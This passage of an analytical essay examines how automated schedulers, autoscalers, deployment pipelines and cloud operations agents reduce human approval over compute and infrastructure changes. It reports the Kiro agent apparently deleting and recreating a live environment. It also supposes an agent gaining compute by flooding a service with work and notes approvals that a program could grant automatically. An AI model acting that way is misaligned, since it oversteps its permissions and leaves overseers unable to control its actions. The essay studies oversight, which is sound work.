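People control this process mainly by setting priorities and quotas. *Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) describes the tiers that Google used in 2019. Jobs in the free tier are not charged for and have no service guarantee. Best-effort batch jobs are cheap and wait in a separate queue until the cell can handle them. A middle tier offers weak guarantees. Production jobs are charged at full price, and Borg evicts lower-tier jobs when necessary to meet their guarantees. A few monitoring jobs rank higher still. Somebody at Google had to decide that a service like Gmail outranks an experiment, and Borg now applies that ranking to every job. An AI laboratory that divides accelerators among its research teams faces the same choices.

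Google's staff allocate quota outside Borg, as part of planning how many machines to buy. They therefore decide months ahead how much hardware users may have, rather than which programs may run. In 2015 this check did not apply to jobs at the lowest priority, where every user had unlimited quota, so only a lack of spare computing capacity could hold those jobs back.

Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption* warns that a malicious user could give their own pods the highest priority and push everyone else's off the machines. An administrator can prevent this by limiting who may use high priorities.

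There are too many jobs for people to approve each one. In 2015, several of Google's cells received more than 10,000 tasks a minute. Tirmazi and colleagues compared Google's records for May 2011 and May 2019, in cells of about the same size. They found that the rate of job submissions had risen 3.7-fold and the number of tasks to place had risen sevenfold, but the scheduler took hardly any longer to place them.

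However, the largest 1% of jobs in Google's 2019 records consumed over 99% of the processor and memory resources. A person could therefore see nearly all of the consumption by reviewing one job in a hundred, but would have to identify the largest jobs in advance, whereas Tirmazi and colleagues measured what each job had used by the end. An owner could also avoid review by splitting a large job into small ones. The pattern may be different for accelerators at an AI company today.

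### From four copies to six

A scheduler places the copies it receives. An autoscaler decides how many there should be. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the rule:

desired copies = ⌈current copies × measured load ÷ target load⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to the next whole number. Suppose a service runs four copies that are 90% busy on average, and its owner has set a target of 60%. The rule gives 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6, so Kubernetes starts two more. If the total work stays the same, the six copies will be 60% busy on average. If the four copies were 80% busy instead, the rule would give 5.33, which also rounds up to six.

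By default, Kubernetes repeats the calculation every 15 seconds and leaves the number of copies unchanged if the load is within 10% of the target, here between 54% and 66%. In each 15-second period it may double the number of copies or add four, whichever is more, so it can go from four copies to six in one step.

Kubernetes removes copies more slowly than it adds them. It keeps the highest number that the rule produced in the last five minutes, and if the owner has chosen several measures of load, it uses whichever one gives the highest number. These defaults make sense for a website, where too few copies mean slow pages and one too many costs a little money. When scaling on processor use, however, Kubernetes counts copies that are still starting up as idle, which keeps it from adding even more while the first ones load.

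If the service is Llama 3 70B, with two H100s per copy, scaling from four copies to six increases the number of accelerators in use from eight to twelve, and nobody is asked to approve the two additional copies of the model. Kubernetes can scale on measures other than processor use, and for a model the owner would probably choose something like the number of waiting requests.

Somebody did agree to this in advance, though, by choosing the target and a maximum number of copies. If the maximum is 600 rather than six, the system can keep adding copies up to 600 as long as the load rises and the scheduler finds accelerators. On a rented cluster, another program can respond to waiting pods by ordering more machines from the provider, up to the quota. A busy afternoon can therefore add copies and machines, and increase the bill, before anyone at either company looks at it.

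The autoscaler measures how busy the copies are, whether the requests come from customers or from a faulty program that sends the same one over and over. So an AI agent without permission to start anything could still raise the number of copies by sending the service enough work. This would be only a weak form of AI reproduction, because the new copies would belong to the service, answer whatever requests reached them, and disappear some minutes after the agent stopped.

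### Automatic limits at Google

An autoscaler can add copies or change how much memory and processor time each copy may use, and Google's Autopilot does both. Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Autopilot* why people are bad at setting these limits. Borg may kill a task that runs out of memory because its limit is too low, but hardly anyone notices the memory that sits unused when a limit is too high. So people ask for far more than they need.

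Autopilot sets the limit from past use. In its simpler version, it records peak memory use every five minutes and gives each reading a weight that halves every 48 hours. It then takes either the highest recent reading or a value that covers most of the weighted use, depending on how badly the job would suffer from running out of memory, and adds a safety margin of 10–15%.

A second version uses machine learning to test every possible limit against the job's history. It scores each limit on how often use would have exceeded it and how often use would have stayed below it, and adds a penalty for changing the current limit. It then picks the limit with the lowest weighted total. Google's engineers set the weights, which roughly reflect the money lost when a service runs short compared with the money spent on machines. By setting them, the engineers decide how much risk to accept for thousands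 of jobs at once.

Rzadca and colleagues followed 500 jobs that switched from manual limits to Autopilot in the same month.

| | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of requested memory that went unused | 75% | 20% |
| Unused memory, in whole machines | 1,870 | 162 |
| Job-days with at least one out-of-memory failure | 348 | 48 |

In a larger sample from across Google, jobs under the machine-learning version left 23% of their memory unused on average. Jobs with manual limits left 46% or 60% unused, depending on how strictly Borg enforced the limit. Jobs under the machine-learning version also had roughly a tenth as many job-days (one job running for one day) with serious memory failures.

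Google's staff measured their own system, and they couldn't randomly assign large production jobs to Autopilot because the owners had to agree first. Jobs that Autopilot handled badly may have stayed on manual limits, which would make Autopilot look better than it should in the larger comparison. The before-and-after figures are less open to this problem because they follow the same jobs, but they leave out any job whose switch failed. Even so, this kind of selection would not easily explain a fall from 75% to 20%.

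Autopilot also removed an approval step. Rzadca and colleagues estimate that changing a limit by hand took half an hour. An engineer edited a configuration file and submitted the change, someone reviewed it, and the engineer then released it and watched the result. In a sample of 10,000 manually managed jobs, people did this 334 times in a month, or about one person's working month. Autopilot changes limits a few hundred times as often. Making even 200 times as many changes by hand would occupy about 200 people full time for those 10,000 jobs.

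Google removed the step gradually. Engineers first ran Autopilot on recorded data, then ran it live but only logged its recommendations. Next, they let it control the jobs of a small fraction of users in one cluster, where other clusters could take over the traffic if a job failed. They then extended it cluster by cluster, with hours in between, and could reverse the change if something looked wrong. Meanwhile, a dashboard showed every owner the limits Autopilot would have chosen for their job. Google finally switched it on by default for new jobs and for small ones, up to about ten machines' worth of resources. Owners received notice and could opt out, and Rzadca and colleagues report almost no complaints. By 2020, jobs under Autopilot accounted for more than 48% of the resources Google used.

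Google replaces the reviewer with upper and lower bounds that owners can set, the team's quota, monitoring, and enough spare copies to absorb an occasional failure. These safeguards limit the damage from a bad change, but none of them checks whether the change makes sense.

In one incident, a new release of a manually managed program had a memory leak: it failed to release memory it no longer needed. At about 17:30 its tasks began to fail and alarms reached the engineer on duty, who raised the memory limit two hours later. Rzadca and colleagues argue that Autopilot would have raised it automatically, probably preventing the failures and giving the engineers more time to find the leak. That seems right, but Autopilot would also have given a faulty program more memory before anyone had investigated why it needed more.

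### Cooling and repairs

Google removed a similar step from the cooling of its data centers. In 2016 its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a system trained on sensor data had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The system recommended settings for pumps, chillers and other equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators told DeepMind that applying them took too much effort and supervision. In 2018 DeepMind announced that the system now controlled the equipment directly, and reported average savings of about 30%.

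Every five minutes, DeepMind's newer system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how much energy different settings would use, and picks those that use the least energy within safety limits. It discards low-confidence actions, and the data center's own control software checks the remaining instructions against its limits before carrying them out. Operators now supervise the system instead of approving each action, and they can take back control at any time.

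Cooling is well suited to this change. Engineers can state in advance how hot a server room may get, thermometers show within minutes whether a setting was a mistake, and the older control system can take over. A safe range for starting copies of an AI model is much harder to define, because no instrument measures whether a copy is doing harm.

At least one large cloud provider has also automated network repair. Malik reports figures from about 18 months at the provider, which has over 12 million network devices and some 3,000 incidents a day. While engineers still approved each repair, the AI system's recommendations were right 94% of the time, but the organization agreed to let it act alone only after extensive demonstrations and safety analysis. The system then resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without a person. The average time to resolve an incident fell from 10.2 hours to five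 minutes, and the system caused no incidents in the two most serious categories.

Malik doesn't say how many of the 3,000 daily incidents qualified. He recommends starting with frequent, simple faults, so the system probably handled easier incidents than the engineers had, which would explain part of the drop from 10.2 hours. With 94% of recommendations correct, about one in 17 was wrong, though a person could still stop it at that stage. Under direct control, other safeguards have to deal with such errors. Malik lists caps on how many devices one action can affect, limits on how fast the system can act, automatic checks that a repair worked, and rollback if it didn't. People review the logs and decide which types of incident to add. The number of types grew from 12 to 47 in six months.

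### What still needs hands or a signature

Technicians still have to bolt servers into racks, connect the cables and replace broken parts, but they have little influence over what runs. When a machine stops responding, Borg marks it as down and restarts its tasks on other machines, usually before a technician arrives with a spare part. According to Verma and colleagues, Google has a few tens of thousands of machines for each engineer who keeps its services running.

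New capacity needs human approval. Executives approve the purchase of accelerators, local authorities may have to permit the building, and a utility has to agree to connect it to the grid, which can take years. Software can't speed up most of this. But these approvals cover a quantity of hardware, and software increasingly determines how much work that hardware does. Moving the 500 jobs to Autopilot freed as much memory as 1,708 machines hold, without anyone ordering new machines. This was ordinary server memory, but compressing a model similarly gets more work out of accelerators already purchased.

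To switch off a workload on Google's Borg, an administrator has to delete the whole job, which Borg allows people with special privileges to do. Stopping the scheduler prevents new jobs from starting but leaves existing ones running, because Google designed Borg so that running tasks continue when its central controller fails. If an administrator kills a single copy, Borg starts a replacement. Deleting a job also ends the jobs it started, but only those Borg has on record as its children, and any others keep running.

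Automated tools can also undo a shutdown. Li and colleagues describe two agents working on the same virtual machine, one trying to delete it permanently and the other trying to delete and replace it. Each retries when a step fails. The machine may end up gone or running, depending on whose commands arrive first, and neither agent detects the other's goal. An administrator who deletes a machine that a repair agent is trying to replace could have the same problem.

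Cutting the power to a data center stops everything running there, whatever its credentials or priority. That includes other customers' work, so an operator would need a very good reason to do it. But a large service usually has copies running at several sites. If one site loses power, a load balancer, which distributes requests among the copies, sends the traffic to the remaining sites. The copies there become busier, and their autoscalers may start more.

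## Deployment pipelines and change approval

An autoscaler with a maximum of six copies cannot start a seventh until someone raises the maximum. That limit is usually set in a configuration file, and at many companies, edits to the file go through the same deployment pipeline as changes to the program itself. If someone reads the edit, they can reject an increase to, for example, 600 copies of Llama 3 70B before any of the new copies start.

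### From commit to live service

Suppose an engineer raises the maximum from 6 to 600 and also changes the code that answers users' requests. The engineer saves the edit as a commit, a lasting record of what changed, and opens a pull request, which asks the team to merge the commit into its shared code. A typical pipeline then works as follows:

1. Software builds the program and runs the team's tests. If a test fails, the change goes no further.
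2. A colleague reads the changed lines and approves them or asks for corrections. This is peer review.
3. After the merge, the pipeline installs the new version for a small share of users, say 1%.
4. Software compares the new version's error rate with the old version's.
5. If the new version does worse, the pipeline restores the old one. Otherwise it extends the new version to more users in stages.

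If the service receives a million requests an hour and normally fails on 0.2% of them, the new version should fail on about 20 of its 10,000 requests in the first hour. Chance typically moves that number by four or five in either direction, so 25 failures would be little evidence of a fault. Sixty would almost certainly mean that the change is faulty, and the pipeline would reverse it without human approval.

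A person decides on this particular change only at the second step, although some companies also require someone to press a button before the release. People also chose the tests and the tolerable error rate, but earlier and for all changes. The automatic comparison would probably miss the new maximum, because 600 copies that work correctly don't raise the error rate. The reviewer has to notice it, or the company needs a rule that blocks it. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), a report from a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys software teams, gives the example of a check that stops any change that would raise computing costs beyond a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it.

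### The change-advisory board

The older way to approve changes to live systems is to send them to a change-advisory board, a committee from outside the team proposing the change. Mojaloop's *Change management*, a manual for organizations that run payment hubs, describes the process. An engineer submits a request for change and assesses its risk. An approver gives a first approval, and the board then reviews the request. The engineer makes the change at the scheduled time and reports whether it worked.

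Boards cannot discuss every change, so companies that use them usually define some "standard changes". These are routine, low-risk jobs, such as renewing a security certificate, for which the board approves the procedure once and engineers repeat it as needed. The board's control then depends on how narrowly it defined the job. If it approves "add a server to the cluster" as a standard change without setting a limit, engineers can add any number of servers without further approval.

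The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, examined how boards work in practice. Its review covered more than one million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019, an average of 35,000 per firm, or nearly 100 a day, according to King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. At some firms the board rejected none, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA suggested that boards may act more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. Most firms said they were confident that they could assess risky changes, but the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that they probably overestimated themselves.

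A board that reviews changes carefully may still have a high approval rate, because teams may withdraw weak proposals before the board sees them. But a board that rejects nothing all year has caught none of the harmful changes that reached it. Some changes in the FCA's sample were harmful. Change was the root cause of 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity, and major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the complexity of major changes, but nobody knows how often those changes would have failed without a board.

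### What DORA found about external approval

In 2019, DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers. They reported how often their organization released software, how long a change took to go live, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes caused failures. DORA used the answers to sort respondents into four groups, from elite to low performers.

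In DORA's survey, respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if an external board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes. DORA also tested whether formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes and found no evidence that it was. The data instead supported the explanation that extra approvals slow down releases, so teams put more changes into each one, and larger releases fail more often.

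These results agree with *Accelerate*, a 2018 book from the same research programme. As quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, the book links external approval to slower delivery and recovery but finds no correlation with the failure rate. One sentence in the 2019 report seems to contradict this. It describes heavyweight approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates" in earlier research, which would literally mean fewer failures. This is probably a slip, because the next paragraph cites the same research for finding no such benefit.

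The survey's design limits what it can prove. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so the sample leans towards people who already favor automated delivery. Respondents described their own organizations at a single point in time, and the analysis rests on correlations. Failures could also lead to more approvals, since DORA observes that organizations often add approvals after bad releases. A company with fragile systems might therefore have both an approval board and many failures, even if the board prevented some.

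The finding on speed is safer to rely on than the finding on failures, because waiting for a committee takes time. The typical respondent in each of the three better groups reported a failure rate between 0 and 15%, so a board that cut a company's failures from 12% to 6% would not move it out of that range. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) also found that firms with effective change management relied much less on manual approval, but it is another survey, and both companies sell automation.

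### Separation of duties

DORA measured service failures, which are mostly accidents. Regulated industries also have to guard against employees who do harm deliberately. An engineer who could change a bank's payment software without anyone else's approval might divert money to a private account, and neither tests nor error rates would reveal the theft. The security standard for payment cards, among other rules, therefore requires separation of duties: someone other than the author must approve each change. Even a reviewer who rarely rejects a change may deter theft, at least until employees learn that nobody reads the changes.

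DORA accepts the rule but argues that a teammate can satisfy it through peer review, as long as a system records who wrote and who approved each change. *Streamlining change approval* warns that members of an approval board who are far removed from a change might not understand its implications. That is a good argument for using peer review to catch honest mistakes, but a teammate is a weaker check against fraud, because the author and reviewer share a manager and a deadline and could collude. A bank could reasonably use peer review for most changes and add an approver from outside the team for the few that move money or grant access. DORA also advises against treating all changes equally, since reviewers then have less attention for the risky ones.

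The rule that authors cannot approve their own changes assumes that the author and the approver are two people. If an engineer asks an agent to write a change and then approves it, the record shows two names, but only one person was involved.

### Agents as authors of infrastructure

The largest study of how agents change infrastructure, *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026), covers 349,156 infrastructure-as-code pull requests on GitHub from January 2025 to May 2026. It sorts them by author into four groups. A "disclosed agent" opened the pull request under its own account or left a signature in the description. A "silent agent" worked under another account, usually a developer's, but left traces in the commits, such as a line reading "Generated with Claude Code". Conventional bots, the third group, mostly update a project's dependencies.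 The study counts everything else as human, so the human group includes agents that left no trace.

| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Share merged | Difference from humans in the same project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | – |
| Silent agent | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |
| Bot | 111,192 | 26 | 51.8% | −29.9 points |

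Agents opened fewer than 100 of these pull requests a month before May 2025. In May 2026 they opened 8,057, or 23% of the total. Their pull requests were also about four times as long as human ones, so each takes longer to read.

Silent agents have the highest overall merge rate because people use them in projects that also merge more human pull requests (86.2%, compared with 75.6% in other projects). Within a single project, and after adjusting for size, tool and month, teams merged silent agents' changes slightly less often than human ones and disclosed agents' changes much less often. Silent agents may do better than disclosed ones because reviewers look harder at a change when they can see that an agent wrote it, or because developers check an agent's work more carefully before submitting it under their own names, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

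Disclosed agents created new infrastructure in 34.0% of their pull requests, compared with 21.4% for humans. Their lower merge rate persisted when Barrak and colleagues compared changes of the same type, so this difference does not explain it. Silent agents made much the same kinds of changes as humans. When agents of either kind extended existing infrastructure, 24.1% of their pull requests widened permissions.

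Barrak and colleagues estimate that a maintainer explicitly rejected only 2.8% of silent agents' unmerged pull requests and 6.4% of disclosed agents'. Many of the others were replaced by newer versions, and most had no stated reason for going unmerged. The share of pull requests left unmerged therefore doesn't measure how often reviewers catch bad changes. Merging doesn't establish quality either. On one narrow measure, agents did about as well as people. In 2,645 matched pairs, 10.4% of agent changes and 10.3% of human changes introduced a pattern that tends to waste resources or make infrastructure harder to manage.

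### What agents may change in the pipeline

Agents also work inside pipelines, for example by repairing a failed build. In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) distinguish two kinds of authority. With data-plane authority, an agent can write a patch or rerun a test. With control-plane authority, it can change the pipeline's own rules, such as who must approve a release or how many errors trigger a rollback. They examined research prototypes and published descriptions of commercial products, including those of GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google. None of these systems let an agent change the pipeline's rules without human approval, and most sent even patches to a person as pull requests.

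Barnes and colleagues call this bounded autonomy. In their analysis, safety comes almost entirely from the approvals and permissions around the agent, since none of the systems offers built-in guarantees about the agent itself. They did not attempt a complete survey, and they acknowledge that vendors' documents may be incomplete or shaped by marketing. They worry that companies will extend an agent's authority in small steps that each look reasonable. But an agent can also gain freedom without new authority if the people who approve its pull requests stop reading them.

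### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at an unnamed software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The company first reached that target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled roughly 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

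The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

Together, these figures mean that for every 100 pull requests before the announcement, the company later had 310. People reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the later 310, so the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Late in the study, people at the company, not agents, also revised the approval rules to let some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

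There was no visible collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss outages, slow-growing defects and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would also miss a harmful change that works as its author intended. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other companies may see a smaller shift.

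### AI reviewers for AI-written code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic ran this reviewer on older code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

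That is a strong result for an additional check, because all of those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time. It is much weaker evidence for replacing people with an AI reviewer. The test included only bugs that had already slipped through, so it could not show how often the AI reviewer would miss bugs that people catch. Anthropic says its engineers wrote the older code, so the test also does not measure how well Claude finds its own mistakes. Anthropic also does not report what share of harmless changes the reviewer flagged.

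If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may miss an error twice for the same reason. A company can choose a reviewing model from another developer, but that may not be enough. Barrak and colleagues used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to label why pull requests had failed to merge, partly to reduce shared errors. Human checks showed that both models had marked most of the maintainers' rejections as "unclear", even where the two agreed. Labelling discussions is a different task from finding bugs, but the result shows that two models can agree because they made the same mistake.

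An AI review also does not mean that anyone at the company understands the code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code while people write fewer review comments per line. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore. They argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless.

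Bodkin and colleagues propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, development of that work and any release that depends on it would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for leading AI developers that sets such a condition. The audits could reveal that a team no longer understood its code, but because the auditor would examine only a sample, most changes would still go live without an audit.

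## AI agents that operate cloud infrastructure

A deployment pipeline gives a colleague time to read a change before it goes live, but an engineer fixing a broken service has much less time and may change a setting first and explain it later. Operations agents now help by investigating faults and proposing repairs, and some can also make the repairs. Li and colleagues report that AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all offer agents for operating and troubleshooting cloud systems. AWS's agent could at first only read customers' systems, but less than five months after its general release it could also change them.

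### From alert to repair

On 31 March, AWS (2026) made its DevOps Agent generally available after a preview. Suppose a company uses it to look after a service that runs copies of Llama 3 70B. An engineer has just released a version that accepts longer texts, and the copies are running out of memory. The repair would go roughly like this:

1. Monitoring software detects the errors and sends an alert, which starts an investigation. The agent judges how serious the fault is and links duplicate alerts to the same investigation.
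2. The agent collects error logs, measurements such as memory use, and records of recent changes to the code and the infrastructure.
3. It forms hypotheses and checks them against this evidence. Here, the memory failures began minutes after the release, which makes the release the likely cause.
4. It writes a mitigation plan, for example to restore the previous version.
5. A person approves the plan, or the customer's settings let software go ahead without approval.
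6. A person or an agent carries out the plan and checks whether the errors have stopped.

Until August, AWS's agent stopped after the fourth step, but the customer could hand its plan to a second agent. AWS re:Post, the company's help site, has instructions for using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to fetch a mitigation plan and then apply the fix. The first agent's read-only access then offers little protection, because the second presumably has the same permissions as the engineer's command line.

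The customer's instructions also shape what the agent does. AWS's *What's new*, a log of changes to the product, shows that in May and June AWS let customers write standing instructions for the agent, gave it a memory of past investigations, and let customers set rules for skipping certain incidents. Skipped incidents stay visible, but someone has to look for them. In May, AWS also raised the limit on connected outside tools from 40 to 500 and added a GitHub connection with write as well as read access. If the customer allows it, an agent that cannot directly change the customer's machines may therefore still be able to edit the files that describe them.

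Since June, a preview feature has let the agent review changes before release. AWS suggests using it when a company's coding agents have produced 15 pull requests overnight. Deriv, a trading platform, runs it on every pull request and gets a verdict of "SAFE", "CAUTION" or "BLOCK" within minutes, compared with hours for earlier reviews. TP ICAP, a financial firm, says that early tests revealed dependencies missing from its change tickets, some of which could have affected other services. Such findings are useful to a change-advisory board, which often has little information beyond the ticket. But if a customer relies on one product to review a change, investigate the resulting fault and plan the repair, a single wrong assumption about the system could affect all three.

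### What AWS's agent may change

The agent gained the ability to make changes on 25 August. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested it three days later and quoted AWS's user guide at length. By default the agent still cannot change anything. A customer has to register a role for it in each account and then switch on "agent actions". After that, several checks apply to every change:

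- The role must permit the action. AWS calls these permissions a ceiling, because the agent never receives all of them at once.
- The action must be on a list of supported actions that AWS maintains.
- The action must not be one that AWS always refuses. The agent will not delete resources, alter the permission boundaries that constrain it, or pass a role to a new machine, even if an operator approves.
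- An operator must approve the particular change.
- The agent then gets temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources.

Takayama tried two staged faults. In the first, he removed a firewall rule so that an application could not reach its database. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule but could not carry it out, because that action was not on AWS's list. In the second, a network route was missing. The agent asked for approval, and after Takayama pressed a button, it added the route and the application recovered. Two tests cannot establish how reliable the agent is, but the first shows that the list can block an action the role allows.

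The upper limit on the agent's permissions rose sharply over the summer. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) is a ready-made set of permissions for the agent's role. On 23 June it allowed ten actions, such as changing a database's settings or updating an autoscaling group. On 19 August, AWS replaced these with permission for everything except the services that manage accounts, identities and credentials, where the policy allows only a few harmless lookups. Even the June version covered the action an engineer would use to raise an autoscaler's maximum from 6 machines to 600. The August version also covers launching machines and requesting more quota, though both may be missing from AWS's list of supported actions, and the agent would refuse to launch a machine that needs a role. AWS maintains both the list and the policy, so a customer that uses them unchanged lets AWS decide how much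 the agent can do. Customers can write a narrower policy themselves.

When the agent needs permission, it pauses and sends a request. AWS's *ApprovalAction* defines the reply, a short message that contains "APPROVED" or "REJECTED" and identifies the paused action. The message can also include the text of the button the user pressed, and AWS's examples are "Approve Exact", "Approve Broader" and "Reject". "Approve Broader" sounds like permission for a class of actions, though AWS does not define it there. No field in the message shows that a person read the request. Unless AWS restricts who can send the message in some other way, a customer could write a program that approves everything.

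A customer can take away the agent's ability to make changes by turning off agent actions or removing the role from an account. Investigations can continue because they use separate roles, which AWS advises customers to keep read-only. AWS also keeps a journal of the agent's activity that nobody can alter, so an investigator can later reconstruct what the agent did.

### The vendor's performance figures

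AWS says that customers and partners in the preview reported up to 75% less time to resolve an incident, 80% faster investigations, and 94% accuracy in finding the root cause. "Up to 75%" describes the best result, not the typical one, and AWS's announcement does not include the number of incidents or the method for judging whether a diagnosis was right. If the 94% figure is right, six in every hundred incidents are misdiagnosed, and each wrong diagnosis could lead to a repair that does nothing or makes things worse. The figures also date from before the agent could change anything, so they do not measure its repairs.

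The customer stories are no stronger as evidence. Western Governors University resolved one disruption in 28 minutes with the agent's help. AWS presents this as a 77% improvement, but the baseline is an estimated two hours, not a measured time.

Zenchef, which makes restaurant software, used the agent to investigate a fault during a company hackathon. AWS's March announcement says the agent traced the fault to wrong access permissions on a machine hosting GitHub. AWS's June product page appears to describe the same incident, with the same hackathon, 20–30 minutes and manager's quotation, but gives the cause as new code that could not handle an unfamiliar database value. Someone may have corrected an error or merged two incidents. In either case, AWS's material doesn't establish whether the agent found the right cause, which is what the 94% figure is supposed to measure.

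A better test would plant known faults in a realistic system and count how many the agent repairs, how long it takes and what else it breaks. Li and colleagues note that recent AI benchmarks are moving towards such operational tasks. Even in a good benchmark, it would be hard to reproduce a real company's outdated documentation and half-finished changes. At Western Governors University, the agent found the answer in internal documentation that nobody had discovered, while at Amazon, as described below, an agent drew bad advice from an old internal page.

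### Several agents on the same infrastructure

An agent can also do damage after diagnosing a fault correctly, if another agent or a person is working on the same machines. Li and colleagues argue that a more capable model would not solve this, because the agent lacks the information it needs. The provider receives individual calls without their purpose, and each agent knows only its own purpose. Human teams cope by agreeing when to make changes and cleaning up afterwards.

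CloudWeaver, a system under development, sits between AI agents and the cloud provider. It keeps one record of all resources and pending operations and shows each agent only the part that concerns its task. Before passing on a call, it checks for conflicts. For example, if one agent is creating a machine in a section of the network, another cannot delete that section until the first has finished.

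CloudWeaver handles quota similarly. Suppose 100 vCPUs are left and two agents each request 60. Today the provider rejects whichever call arrives second. CloudWeaver would reserve 60 for the first agent and stop the second request before it reached the provider. It is also meant to tell an agent when its task conflicts with someone else's, so that the agent can change its plan instead of retrying.

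Preventing two operations from colliding doesn't determine which should prevail, so the design would help an administrator whose shutdown a repair agent keeps undoing only if someone also gave the administrator's commands priority. Li and colleagues have so far tested the design on a representative set of Azure calls and describe their results as preliminary.

### The Kiro outage

The best-known case of an agent disrupting a cloud service happened inside AWS in December 2025. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Reuters' summary of the report, engineers had allowed the agent, Kiro, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A tool that customers use to track their costs was down for 13 hours.

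Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, attributing the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Storage, databases and rented machines kept working. Amazon argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with a manual change.

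| | Financial Times, as other outlets relay it | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro deleted and recreated an environment | A role with the wrong permissions |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Extent | A cost-management tool, in part of mainland China | The same tool, in one region |
| Second incident | Yes, also involving an AI tool | No second event affected AWS |

The two explanations of the cause are compatible. Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment, and the engineer's role could have let the deletion go through. Gizmodo, also drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but that this engineer had broader permissions than usual. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* adds that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts. A person with that role could have deleted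 the same environment, as Amazon says, but an engineer who knew that customers were using it might well have looked for a less destructive repair first. Amazon's statement does not mention the deletion.

The disagreement over a second incident may also be smaller than it looks. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Financial Times later reported that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which implies that an incident occurred without affecting customers.

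Malik complains that organizations treat human errors as chances to learn and AI errors as failures of the whole system. Amazon, at least publicly, did the opposite and blamed the human. Blaming the human protects the reputation of a product Amazon sells, but it also identifies a problem Amazon can fix, because narrowing a role's permissions is easier than making an agent's choices predictable. AWS's DevOps Agent, as released in August, would refuse this kind of deletion even with approval.

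### Amazon's new sign-off rules

Amazon confirms that it added one human approval step after the Kiro outage, listing "mandatory peer review for production access" among its new safeguards. As worded, this means that a second person must agree before someone gets access to live systems, but not necessarily that anyone reviews each action taken with that access. If the reviewer approves a broad role for an engineer who then lets an agent use it, the agent could make the same mistake again.

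Another rule comes from Amazon's shopping business, which is separate from AWS. In March 2026, its website and app went down for nearly six hours after what the company called an erroneous code deployment. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting of engineers that month, which described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. In the note, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need engineers senior to them to sign off AI-assisted changes. Fortune (2026) repeats this as a reported plan. The evidence for this rule is an internal document that the Financial Times saw, whereas Amazon itself has published the peer-review rule.

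Amazon disputes how much AI contributed to these outages. According to Fortune, the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The Financial Times, which says it saw both versions of the document, also reports that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The deletion may have been made to correct a mistake or to remove an embarrassing detail.

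If Amazon's account is right, a rule that covered only AI-written code would have missed the one incident in which AI played a part, because a person made the change. A rule for "AI-assisted" changes could catch it, but only if the engineer mentioned the advice. Barrak and colleagues found that many agents on GitHub already work under developers' own accounts. The senior engineer reviewing the change would also have to know that the wiki was out of date, or the advice would seem as sensible to them as it did to the engineer who followed it.

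### From approving changes to setting limits

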